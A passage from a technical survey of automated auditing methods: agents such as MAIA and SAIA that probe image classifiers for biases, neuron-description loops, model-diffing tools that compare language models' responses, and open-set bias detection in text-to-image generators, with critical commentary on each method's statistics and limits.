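If the classroom picture scores higher, SAIA can edit it to change the room but keep the bear, and see whether the score falls. In the published run, SAIA first concluded that the detector favoured teddy bears in educational settings. It then generated a new batch of test images, which didn't fit that conclusion because the highest scores were more closely associated with direct interaction with a child than with the setting. SAIA went back to experimenting with narrower hypotheses. The mistake was easy to make because pictures of classrooms often contain children.

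### MAIA's experiments

To look for biases, Rott Shaham and colleagues connected MAIA to ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier. They gave MAIA a class name and asked it to find settings where the classifier's probability for that class dropped, or a subset of the class to which the classifier gave higher probabilities. For some classes, such as flagpoles, MAIA reported that the classifier behaved uniformly across the images it tested. This is reassuring, because an agent told to find a bias could easily invent one. But the researchers call the experiment exploratory and the failures it found broad, and they report no error rates on held-out photographs, so MAIA's descriptions are still hypotheses.

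MAIA was tested more rigorously on *neurons*, the individual units inside a network. A neuron outputs a number for each image, just as a classifier outputs a class score, so the same loop applies. MAIA described 100 neurons in each of three networks. For comparison, an earlier system called MILAN described each neuron in a single pass from the images that scored highest on it. Human experts also described a quarter of the neurons, using MAIA's tools.

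To score the descriptions, the researchers had GPT-4 turn each one into 14 prompts, seven for images that should activate the neuron strongly and seven for unrelated images. They pooled the prompts from all three sources, giving 42 per neuron. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts that fitted best and the seven that fitted worst, and the researchers measured the neuron's response to the resulting images. Pooling penalises incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the description mentions only trains, a prompt about dogs may be among the seven worst fits and still produce a strong response.

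MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'. The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons with known correct descriptions. For these neurons, human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to the experts' 53% of the time.

### SAIA's self-test

MAIA decides when to stop experimenting, and it sometimes settles on a description after one striking image. SAIA, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has to pass a test before it can stop early. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 show the target object, but only the first ten have the attribute that supposedly matters. An image generator generates the images, and the subject model scores them.

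If the two groups' average scores differ by more than a set threshold, SAIA reports its conclusion. Otherwise, it receives the 20 images with their scores, along with ten of the highest-scoring real photographs, and begins another round of experiments. The instructions for this step attribute the failed hypothesis to "a fellow scientist", which may make the model more likely to abandon it. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. If no conclusion has passed after ten, it stops and returns the one whose predictions best matched the scores.

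The self-test needs no labels and no knowledge of the right answer, so it works on any model that scores images. But it is weaker than a test on held-out data, because each extra round gives SAIA another chance to pass by luck, and the images come from a generator rather than from the places where people will use the model. Before acting on the result, an engineer still needs to measure an error-rate gap on real photographs.

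### A benchmark of 130 artificial models

To find out how often SAIA is right, its developers built 130 object recognition models with 18 kinds of known dependencies. They include detectors that respond more strongly to buses when they are red, benches when they are wooden and birds when they are on beaches. Others depend on the age or gender of the person with the object. One of these, probably the detector in the run above, responds more strongly to teddy bears when a young person is present.

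Each model combines two ready-made ones. An object detector looks for the target and gives it a score. If it finds the target, a second model checks for the attribute. The combined model returns the full score if the attribute is present and a reduced score if it is absent. If there is no target, it returns a low random score.

A number α between 0 and 1 sets the size of the reduction, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text says the model multiplies the score by α and also that a higher α means stronger reliance. Multiplying by 0.9 would barely change the score, so the two statements conflict. The appendix shows how accuracy changes with α. It falls by less than five percentage points for values up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5, so α must be the share of the score that the model removes:

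score without the attribute = (1 − α) × full score.

SAIA's developers tested α at 0.9 and 0.5. If a bird on a beach scores 0.80, the same bird elsewhere scores 0.08 when α is 0.9 and 0.40 when α is 0.5. One line in the appendix labels α = 1.0 as "no discount", which must be a slip, because a higher α means a larger discount.

Their main measure is the *predictiveness score*. They use a description to generate ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, then apply a threshold to the model's actual scores and count how many of the 20 predictions are right. For example, if nine of the first ten score high and seven of the second ten score low, predictiveness is 16/20, or 0.8. Guessing would give about 0.5.

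SAIA's descriptions became more predictive over successive rounds at both settings and were more predictive than those of every competing method. One competitor was a version of MAIA with the same tools and language model but no self-test. Another ran that version ten times and kept the most predictive description. SAIA outperformed this one too, so feedback seems to help more than repeated attempts. However, SAIA has a built-in advantage over the single-run methods, because the self-test that determines when it stops uses almost the same measure as predictiveness.

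The developers also used an LLM judge, which doesn't have this problem. GPT-4 received the correct description and two candidates, and chose the candidate closer in meaning to the correct one. When reliance was strong, it preferred SAIA's description between 59% and 62% of the time, depending on the competitor. SAIA's advantage could be modest, or it could be larger but hidden because the judge had to pick a winner even in ties. If both descriptions were equally good in 80% of cases and SAIA's was better in the rest, such a judge would prefer SAIA's 60% of the time.

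The benchmark doesn't test very well whether SAIA can find biases that its instructions don't already suggest. The instructions suggest looking for biases related to context, demographics, image quality and spurious features, and give two examples, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on beaches. Many of the 130 models depend on a colour or a setting, including beaches. SAIA did less well on models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector biased towards men.

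### Two attributes at once

Another ten models each depend on two attributes. Five require both, such as a bench detector that needs a wooden bench and a beach. The other five respond fully to either one.

| Full score requires | Agent | Found neither attribute | Found one | Found both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both attributes (5 models) | MAIA | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both attributes (5 models) | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
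| Either attribute (5 models) | MAIA | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either attribute (5 models) | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the "and" cases and 20% of the "or" cases, while MAIA never found both. The difference on the "and" models is large, but each agent was tested on only five of them, and Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of just under 0.05. The self-test probably helps because it includes images with only one of the two attributes. If SAIA has concluded that the detector responds to wooden benches, some of the wooden benches in the test will be away from beaches and score low, which shows that the conclusion is incomplete.

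The developers suggest that SAIA does badly on "or" models because it stops after finding one attribute, but this can't be the whole explanation, since in three of the five cases it found neither. These models are also harder to study by editing. A wooden bench on a beach keeps its full score if the agent changes only the wood to metal or only the beach to a park, so changing one thing at a time makes both attributes look irrelevant. SAIA's answer for the bench model was traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, and such benches are often wooden.

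### Dependencies in CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA's developers then applied it to CLIP and YOLOv8, two models used in practice. CLIP scored each image by its similarity to a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist", and YOLOv8 had been trained to detect objects for autonomous driving. The developers checked the findings on real photographs with and without each attribute.

| Model and target | Attribute SAIA found | Average score on generated images, with / without | Average score on real images, with / without |
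| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The real images support the findings unevenly, although the paper concludes that they strongly support all of them. The difference for teachers shrinks from 0.05 on generated images to 0.02 on real ones, and for a fifth target, wine glasses, it shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01. Differences this small are hard to interpret without the number of photographs or the spread of their scores. The YOLOv8 results are much stronger, and both differences are larger on real images than on generated ones.

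Even the crosswalk result doesn't establish the cause. Pedestrians away from crosswalks may be smaller in the picture or partly hidden, like the distant birds in the earlier example. The finding is still worth following up, because a detector that gives these pedestrians an average score of 0.07 probably misses many of them. The teacher result may not be a failure, because in many photographs the classroom is the only sign that the person is a teacher. SAIA's developers leave it to the user to decide which dependencies are harmful.

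### Loops with a fixed experiment

Two other systems also improve a description by generating images repeatedly, but they run the same experiment each time. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the words that make a classifier respond most strongly to a class. It needs access to the classifier but no photographs or labels. The language model BERT fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns the sentence into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture. Every step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change to BERT's input would affect the score, and it adjusts the input to raise the score.

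This signal was too weak to work by itself after passing through the image generator. DEXTER therefore also keeps track of the best word so far for each gap, judged by the word's average result to prevent one lucky picture from deciding. For a single class, it minimises

loss = −log *p* − Σ log *sᵢ*,

where *p* is the classifier's probability for the class and *sᵢ* is the probability BERT gives to the best word so far for gap *i*. The system stores the pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class and captions them, and a vision-language model uses the captions to write a report on the classifier's preferences.

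In a study with 100 online participants, Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER's pictures with those of an earlier method, DiffExplainer, and with heatmaps of the regions the classifier used. Participants more often found that DEXTER's pictures matched in meaning and context, while DiffExplainer's matched better in shape, texture and colour. The study did not test the written reports, so it provides no direct evidence that they are accurate.

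*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop to describe neurons. It needs only the neuron's activations, whereas DEXTER also needs gradients, which show how each change would affect the score. LINE starts a scoreboard with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. An image generator then draws the concept five times, and the neuron's average activation on those images becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to generalise from the top three concepts, and LINE returns the highest-scoring concept. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the generalisation step suggested "physical exercise".

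Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three single-pass methods. The main test checks whether images generated from a label activate the neuron more than other images do. LINE averaged an AUROC of 0.95 and came first on all six networks. On ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it scored 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best single-pass method. But LINE chooses its labels by how strongly generated images activate the neuron, so the test favours it. A second test uses a separate vision-language model to rate how well images fit the label, then measures whether the neuron responds more strongly to images that fit better. On this test, the single-pass method DnD did better than LINE on both networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene images.

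On average, about a quarter of LINE's concepts were missing from the predefined vocabularies, so a good predefined vocabulary may be enough for most neurons.

Neither system can easily identify a cause, because both search for whatever produces the strongest response. If a picture of a child in a classroom scores highly, the score doesn't show whether the child or the classroom matters. Testing this requires a picture with only one of them, which is the kind of experiment MAIA and SAIA can design. A strong response is not in itself a failure, so to describe a failure, an auditor also needs to find images of the right object that the classifier scores poorly.

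### When the loop is worth its cost

A ten-round SAIA experiment cost about $3 with 2025 models, and each round took 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics card. SAIA usually runs two to four rounds, so each target would cost roughly $0.60 to $1.20 and take 20 to 80 minutes. Auditing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost around $600 to $1,200 and take two to eight weeks on that card. B2T needed only about half an hour for almost 20,000 portraits. SAIA's cost per useful finding could be much higher than its cost per target, since the SAIA paper reports five dependencies in CLIP and YOLOv8 but not how many targets SAIA tried.

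Agents use more computation than one-pass methods but don't always produce better descriptions. In an appendix, Rott Shaham and colleagues compare MAIA with CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match a neuron's top images to a phrase in one pass. They measured the difference in a neuron's activation between images that should excite it, according to the description, and images that shouldn't. On ResNet-152, the difference was about 2.2 for both methods. On CLIP's own image network, CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead, at 1.8 to 1.7. MAIA had a clear lead only on the third network, DINO. Agents also did no better than a one-shot method in a test on circuit analysis, which traces how the parts of a network work together.

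The loop is most useful when the existing images can't separate two explanations. In another experiment, Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against its own type of background. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and picked out 22 that seemed to respond to the dog whatever the background. The researchers retrained the final layer using only those neurons, and accuracy on test images with different backgrounds rose from 73.1% to 83.7%. They also had GPT-4V, the model MAIA runs on, describe each neuron's top images in one pass, and kept the 23 neurons whose descriptions were about dogs. Retraining with those neurons gave an accuracy of only 69.0%. When a breed and its background nearly always appear together, more of the same pictures won't show which one a neuron responds to, so it helps to generate the dog against a different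 background. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because MAIA had to judge whether each neuron was robust, while GPT-4V only had to describe what it saw.

A sensible compromise is to choose a few targets with a method that needs little compute, then have an agent study them. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, recommend this for classifiers that base their predictions on a small set of named concepts. They argue that a single CLIP pass needs little compute but tends to miss a concept's exact boundaries, while an agent can test those boundaries but is too expensive to run on thousands of candidates. They first select the few dozen concepts that a task needs, which is few enough for an agent to name them and a person to check the names. The person also has to judge whether the classifier should use each concept, since an accurately named concept can still be a shortcut.

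## Describing how language models differ from one another

An image classifier's output can be checked against a label, but many requests to a chat model have no single correct answer. If a user asks for a short biography of an invented historical figure, nobody can mark the response as an error. An auditor can still describe what the model tends to do, such as naming most of these figures Elara. To find out whether a tendency is peculiar to one model, the auditor must compare that model with a second one, often an earlier version of the first. *Model diffing* means giving two models the same fixed collection of prompts, called the *prompt bank*, and describing how their responses differ.

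Comparing two language models takes more than one response from each, because either model might respond differently the next time. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. One complained that a single output from one model could also have come from the other. The participants therefore read many responses, but they had no agreed way to measure how varied the responses were. One participant described stories with different plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked whether they were similar. The methods below use language models to read and describe the responses, and then test the descriptions.

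### Traits that tell two chatbots apart

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure what users notice when one chatbot feels different from another. Each trait, or "vibe", is a scale with two ends, such as formal to friendly. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' responses, five prompts at a time, and lists scales on which the responses differ. It then merges duplicate scales.

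Two less expensive models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, judge which response in each pair is higher on the scale. A pair scores 1 if it is model A's response, −1 if it is model B's, and 0 for a tie. As in D3, each judge gets every pair in both orders, and its verdict counts as a tie if it depends on the order. VibeCheck keeps a trait only if it passes two checks:

- The judges agree with each other. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, must be at least 0.2.
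- The trait separates the models. Its average score must be at least 0.05 away from zero.

Two simple classifiers use the scores on the remaining traits. One predicts which model wrote which response, and the other predicts which response the user preferred. In the next round, GPT-4o receives pairs that the first classifier got wrong and looks for traits that would explain them.

VibeCheck's main test used Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' responses and vote for one. Llama 3 70B was about as popular there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, even though both beat it on standard benchmarks. VibeCheck found that Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. The traits it found identified the model 80% of the time and predicted the user's preference 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing on each. As a baseline, GPT-4o listed ten likely traits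 without reading any responses. These identified the model 72% of the time and predicted preference as well as VibeCheck's traits did, so reading the responses helped to tell the models apart but not to predict which one users preferred.

In other experiments, LLM judges supplied the preferences, and accuracy was higher. On mathematics problems, the traits predicted 73% of preferences between GPT-4o and Llama 405B. However, the judges preferred GPT-4o 76% of the time, so always choosing GPT-4o would have been slightly more accurate.

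Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck with 200 annotators who, in an earlier project, had described how ChatGPT's answers differ from people's. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT sticks to the question while people digress, and that ChatGPT may make up facts. The second matters most in an audit for failures. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed these differences because they reflect weaknesses of GPT models. Another likely reason is that recognising an invented fact, unlike a formal tone, takes knowledge from outside the text.

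The judges had trouble even with some traits that are visible in the text. Their kappa was 0.62 for humour but only 0.32 for the use of personal pronouns. A program can count pronouns exactly, so for countable traits like this one, a count is better evidence than a judge. Llama used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as the other models. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later systems kept the basic design.

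### A blind test for side effects

Developers who modify a model for one purpose also need to know what else has changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* describes an auditor for this task. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sorts the prompt bank into clusters of similar prompts, and both models respond to every prompt. It sets some prompts in each cluster aside for testing.
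2. The proposer, GPT-5, reads 20 responses from each model to the other prompts in a cluster. It describes the difference in no more than about 100 words, with more attention to content than to style.
3. The verifier, Qwen3-Next-80B, receives the description along with one held-out prompt and one model's response. It doesn't know which model wrote the response, and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the original model.
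4. The auditor calculates the AUROC of these ratings and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to keep the false discovery rate at 5%.

The judges in VibeCheck compare two responses side by side, but this verifier has to assign a single response to a model. A description such as "more detailed" is much less useful without a second response for comparison. The auditor also tests each successful description on prompts from other clusters. If the description's AUROC falls sharply there, the difference is specific to one subject.

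Each description cost about $0.09 on average, or $18 for the 200 in a full comparison, excluding the cost of generating the responses. The verifier processes most of the text but is so cheap that GPT-5 accounts for more than half of the cost. At these prices, doubling the number of responses the verifier rates would make the test more sensitive and add only one to three cents per description.

To test the auditor on planted differences, the researchers instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a particular kind of person and left another copy unchanged. They did this four times for each of 36 personas. In one example, the persona was a believer in Hinduism, and the prompt asked whether the model would say that same-sex attraction is natural. The unchanged copy answered as a neutral AI, while the copy with the persona cited the Vedas. GPT-5 correctly described the latter as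 answering "through a Hindu-dharma lens".

For each persona, the researchers left out the prompts about that persona and used the other 35 clusters. In every run, at least one description named the persona, and on average 65% of the clusters produced one that did. The 65% is more informative because an LLM judge decided whether each description named the persona, and even a small error rate would make a false match likely in any given run. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of descriptions, 35 attempts would produce at least one false match in 83% of runs. Two of the researchers checked 60 descriptions by hand. They agreed with each other on 77% of them, and one agreed with the judge on 83% and the other on 77%.

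A description can pass the blind test without identifying the real change. Descriptions that didn't name the persona had an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that did. The ones that didn't name it usually described a related but vaguer trait, which was enough to tell the two copies apart.

### Three modified models

The researchers then audited three real modifications with three prompt banks. Persona contains 135 sets of statements that express a trait or belief, and the model says whether it would make each statement. BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and politics, which the model finishes. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs, with their average AUROC in brackets. The paper's main text swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA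 counts.

| Modification | Persona (135 descriptions) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

These counts include repeated side effects, because the proposer works on each cluster independently and often describes the same change again. The auditor reduces the repetition by periodically giving the proposer the themes it has already covered. A language model also summarises the successful descriptions into themes, but nobody has tested the themes themselves.

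*Reasoning distillation* trains a model on another model's written reasoning. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. As expected, the distilled model worked through prompts step by step. It also identified itself as an AI more often, favoured human oversight and rejected harmful ideas that the original sometimes endorsed. The researchers suggest that these attitudes came from DeepSeek-R1 along with the reasoning. However, the original seems to be the raw Llama model, which was not trained as an assistant, so training it on almost any assistant's responses might have had a similar effect. Comparing the distilled model with the ordinary chat version of Llama would help to separate the two explanations.

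A yes-or-no questionnaire can also miss differences between the distilled model and the original. The distilled model's probability of agreeing with narcissistic statements was only 0.04 higher than the original's, but the verifier could tell the two models' responses apart with an AUROC of 0.90. The original gave blunt verdicts mixed with anecdotes and flattery, while the distilled model analysed what each statement meant. Cutting this description to one sentence lowered its AUROC to 0.75. The long descriptions combine several differences, so a high AUROC doesn't show that every part is accurate or equally useful.

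*Knowledge editing* changes particular facts in a model by altering its weights directly. The researchers made ten such edits to Llama 3 8B. One gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died, and another placed Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. The edited model tended to bring up Albania, Belarus and the USSR on unrelated subjects. When completing sentences about entertainers, it often described them as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination. The description of this change had an AUROC of 0.88 on prompts about entertainers but only 0.56 on other BOLD prompts.

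The edits are the obvious explanation, but this is still a guess. Repeating the experiment with cities in South America, for example, would show whether the drift depends on the content of the edits. The edited model also turned open questions into questionnaires with rating scales, perhaps because the edits had used a rigid question format. It also appeared more willing to justify deception and harm, but the evidence for this is weaker. The selected examples had AUROCs of just under 0.6. On the yes-or-no version of Persona, the average change was only about 0.015, so a standard benchmark would have shown little sign of any of these effects.

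*Unlearning* is training meant to remove specific knowledge, in this case Llama 2 7B's knowledge of Harry Potter. No description passed on the Persona prompts and hardly any did on TruthfulQA. The ten that passed on BOLD describe a model that leaves blanks, gives vague answers and makes more factual mistakes. The unlearning test was the most sensitive of the three, with 400 ratings per description compared with 120 for distillation. At the strictest threshold, a description needed an AUROC of 0.68 to pass with 120 ratings but only 0.60 with 400. The low count therefore suggests that the side effects were small.

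The totals were small enough to depend on the choice of verifier. When the researchers repeated the audits with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or GPT-5 nano as the verifier, the total for unlearning fell from ten to one or two, while the totals for distillation changed much less. Bias is an unlikely explanation for Qwen's better results, because the verifier isn't told which model wrote a response. Qwen may be better at detecting faint differences. Before retraining a model because of such a finding, a developer should still read some of the responses.

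None of the BOLD descriptions mentions Harry Potter. The researchers regard this as a strength, because the auditor found side effects without prompts about the books. But someone who didn't already know about the unlearning couldn't have discovered its target from this audit.

### Common differences and rare ones

Like VisDiff's ranking, the blind test favours common differences. If a modified model gives dangerous advice in 3.4% of its responses and the original never does, the 20 responses given to the proposer have about a 50% chance of including an example. Even a perfect description would have an AUROC of only 0.517, while the weakest descriptions that passed in the three audits had about 0.57. Clustering helps if the dangerous responses are concentrated in a few subjects, because the rate in those clusters will be higher.

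*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* studies methods that use more of the responses to propose differences between models. Its auditors collect both models' responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and test their descriptions on another 500. The researchers compare two ways of writing the descriptions.

The language-model method adapts VibeCheck. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences in every pair of responses, and a program removes the models' names and clusters the differences by meaning. Gemini then summarises each cluster in one description. If at least 65% of the differences in the cluster point to the same model, the description names that model. Otherwise, the program discards the description.

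The other method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature is active on relatively few texts, and many have a recognisable meaning. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the responses, and the program looks for features that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. Gemini turns these features into descriptions. The auditor needs access to Llama's internals, but not to those of the models being compared.

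Some of the main findings appear below, with how often each behaviour occurs on the test prompts and how accurately its description identifies the model.

| Model | Method | Description | Frequency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Language model | Gives much shorter responses | 82.6% | 94.2% |
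| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Autoencoder | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice as a simple solution | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Gemma, trained to assume the user is female | Language model | Confidently invents information | 26.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini, preview version | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini, preview version | Autoencoder | Uses more of the characters that make up tables | 9.2% | 95.7% |

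The harmful-advice finding for Qwen 2.5 7B is the most important in the table, but it would rank near the bottom by frequency. It is based on 17 of the 500 test prompts, so the perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%. The autoencoder's version covers five times as many prompts, presumably because "counter-intuitive" advice is a broader category than dangerous advice. Frequency therefore depends on the description's wording as well as the model's behaviour. A safety audit should keep rare, accurate descriptions separate from common ones, and have a person read the examples.

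The change in length is easier to confirm. Qwen's responses averaged 496 tokens before the training and 68 after it. Only the language-model method reported this, though it was by far the more visible change. Overall, the two methods did about equally well on accuracy and frequency. The language model tended to describe behaviour, while the autoencoder often described particular words or symbols.

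The researchers also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a stable release and a later preview. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, a change Google had not documented. When the researchers measured this directly, tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's, and the share with formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. These measurements are strong evidence because they don't depend on an LLM judge. But the average accuracy of all the descriptions was 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the autoencoder, compared with more than 87% for the two models with planted behaviours. Differences between ordinary releases are probably subtler than planted ones.

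A third method looks for the exact point in a response where the models would continue differently. At each position, it calculates

score = KL / (*H*₁ + *H*₂),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' predictions for the next token differ. *H*₁ and *H*₂ measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the uncertainty favours places where the models confidently disagree. On the Gemini versions, the high scores mostly led to trivial differences, such as whether a heading used a heading mark or bold type.

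### What the prompts leave out

Both methods missed the behaviour planted in Gemma 2 9B, which was assuming that the user is a woman. They reported only side effects of the training, including shorter responses, repetition and invented facts. The model did show the planted behaviour when the researchers asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. The researchers generated 200 responses from each model to each of those prompts, and both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

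They repeated the check with 513 suitable prompts from a pool of almost 20,000 and still found no difference. The judge was also inconsistent. Two travel articles about Morocco both advised modest clothing "especially for women", but it marked only one as assuming a female reader. The main problem, though, was that the behaviour hardly appeared in the responses, so even a better proposer would have had almost nothing to describe.

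The choice of prompts made a large difference in the persona experiment. Statements about wanting a large following led to descriptions that named 95% of the other personas, while statements of conservative politics led to descriptions that named only 41%. When the researchers told the model to oppose LGBTQ rights, only 10% of the other clusters revealed that persona, probably because the model was reluctant to play the part. Yet statements opposing those rights were among the best prompts for revealing other personas, at 87%.

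Developers can choose prompts that target a change they are worried about, and the Gemma researchers suggest doing this to find the gender assumption. But someone has to suspect the assumption first. A broad prompt bank requires less foresight, although 1,000 real conversations were not broad enough here. The side-effects paper proposes an adaptive bank that adds prompts in areas where the models already seem to differ. This could make subtle differences, such as the effects of unlearning, easier to detect, but Gemma's responses to WildChat would have provided little evidence to guide the choice of new prompts.

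The form of the prompts also limits what an audit can find. The side-effects auditor judges one response at a time, and its developers limited responses to 112 tokens to save memory and money. It can't detect a change that emerges only after several turns of conversation or late in a long agent task. The developers suggest giving the verifier short records of whole interactions. Longer records would provide more evidence of how a model behaves, but fewer would fit in a prompt, and the proposer could more easily overlook the step that matters.

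## Finding unlisted biases in text-to-image generators

A text-to-image generator has to fill in whatever its prompt leaves open. A prompt for a picture of a dog playing doesn't specify a place, so a lawn, a beach and a kitchen floor are all acceptable. In *MineTheGap*, Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) used FLUX.1 Schnell, a generator from Black Forest Labs, to produce 15 images from one such prompt, and the dog was consistently on a field of grass.

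As with a chat model's open-ended responses, none of those images is a mistake on its own, so the auditor has to generate many from the same prompt and count how often each choice occurs. If only half of the images should show grass, one image with grass doesn't show a bias, but ten in a row would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

Most audits of generators have checked a fixed list of attributes, usually gender, race and age. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) criticised existing evaluations for looking only at social biases. A fixed list of social attributes leaves out things like grass, and gender is irrelevant to a picture of a house on a mountain. When Cohen and colleagues had a language model sort the concepts missing from four generators' images, places and settings came up most often. *Open-set bias detection*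 looks for biases without a predefined list.

### Biases proposed from captions

D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *OpenBias*, split the work into three stages:

1. A language model, Llama, reads captions of real photographs and lists the biases that might appear in images generated from each one. For every bias, it supplies a set of classes and a question. For "A picture of a doctor", one bias is the person's gender, the classes are "male" and "female", and the question is "What is the gender of the doctor?" It also notes whether the caption already answers the question.
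2. The generator produces ten images from each caption.
3. A visual question-answering model, LLaVA-1.5, looks at each image and picks a class or "unknown". The program discards the unknowns and computes a severity from the shares of the remaining classes.

For *K* classes with shares *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the score is

severity = 1 + (Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*) / log *K*.

This is 1 minus the entropy of the shares, divided by the highest entropy they could have. It is 0 when all classes are equally common and 1 when every image falls into the same class. Suppose the classes for a dog's surroundings are grass, beach and indoors:

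| Grass / beach / indoors | Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* | Divided by ln 3 | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | −0.6390 | −0.5817 | 0.418 |
| 34% / 33% / 33% | −1.0985 | −0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The score depends on which classes the language model proposed. If a generator divides its images evenly between grass and beach, the severity is 0 if those are the only classes, but 0.37 if the list includes a third class that never occurs. Small samples also inflate the score. With three classes and ten images, even a balanced generator would average about 0.1, because chance rarely produces an even split.

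D'Incà and colleagues compute the severity for each caption separately and for all captions pooled. The results can differ completely. For example, if a generator always shows men for half of the captions and always shows women for the other half, the severity is 1 for each caption and 0 for the pooled captions.

The biases found in three versions of Stable Diffusion included yellow trains and Apple laptops, which no list of social attributes would include. But the search still favours familiar biases, because the program drops any bias that the language model proposed for fewer than 30 captions. The language model also works from the captions alone, so it can't propose a bias that only the images would reveal.

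D'Incà and colleagues checked their results for 36 professions against earlier measurements of gender bias, on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (one gender only). They report high agreement on all professions, with an average difference of 0.20. That overstates the agreement, because six professions differ by more than 0.4. The largest difference is for "cook", which scores 0.00 (an even split) in one set of measurements and 0.82 (about 91% one gender) in the other. Different prompts or generators may explain some of the disagreement.

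### Comparing a prompt with its alternatives

*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) also starts with a language model's guesses, but uses the generator to show what the alternatives would look like. For each prompt, GPT-3 lists relevant *bias axes*, such as gender or culture, and writes *counterfactual prompts* that change one thing along an axis. For "a philosopher", these might include "a female philosopher" and "a male philosopher". The generator produces 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual, so a prompt with five axes and four counterfactuals on each needs 1,008 images.

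A vision-language model answers questions about every image, and the program counts the words in its answers. The Concept Association Score (CAS) compares the counts for the original prompt, *w*, with those for a counterfactual, *w′*:

CAS = Σ min(*w*, *w′*) / Σ max(*w*, *w′*).

It is 1 if the counts are identical and 0 if the two sets have no words in common. Here is an invented example:

| Word | "A philosopher" | "A male philosopher" | "A female philosopher" |
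| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | 40 | 47 | 2 |
| woman | 8 | 1 | 46 |
| book | 20 | 19 | 22 |

The CAS is (40 + 1 + 19)/(47 + 8 + 20) = 0.80 for the male counterfactual and (2 + 8 + 20)/(40 + 46 + 22) = 0.28 for the female one, so the original images are much closer to the male set. The program then computes one number per axis by dividing the mean absolute deviation of the scores by the largest possible deviation. With two counterfactuals, this equals the difference between their scores, here 0.52.

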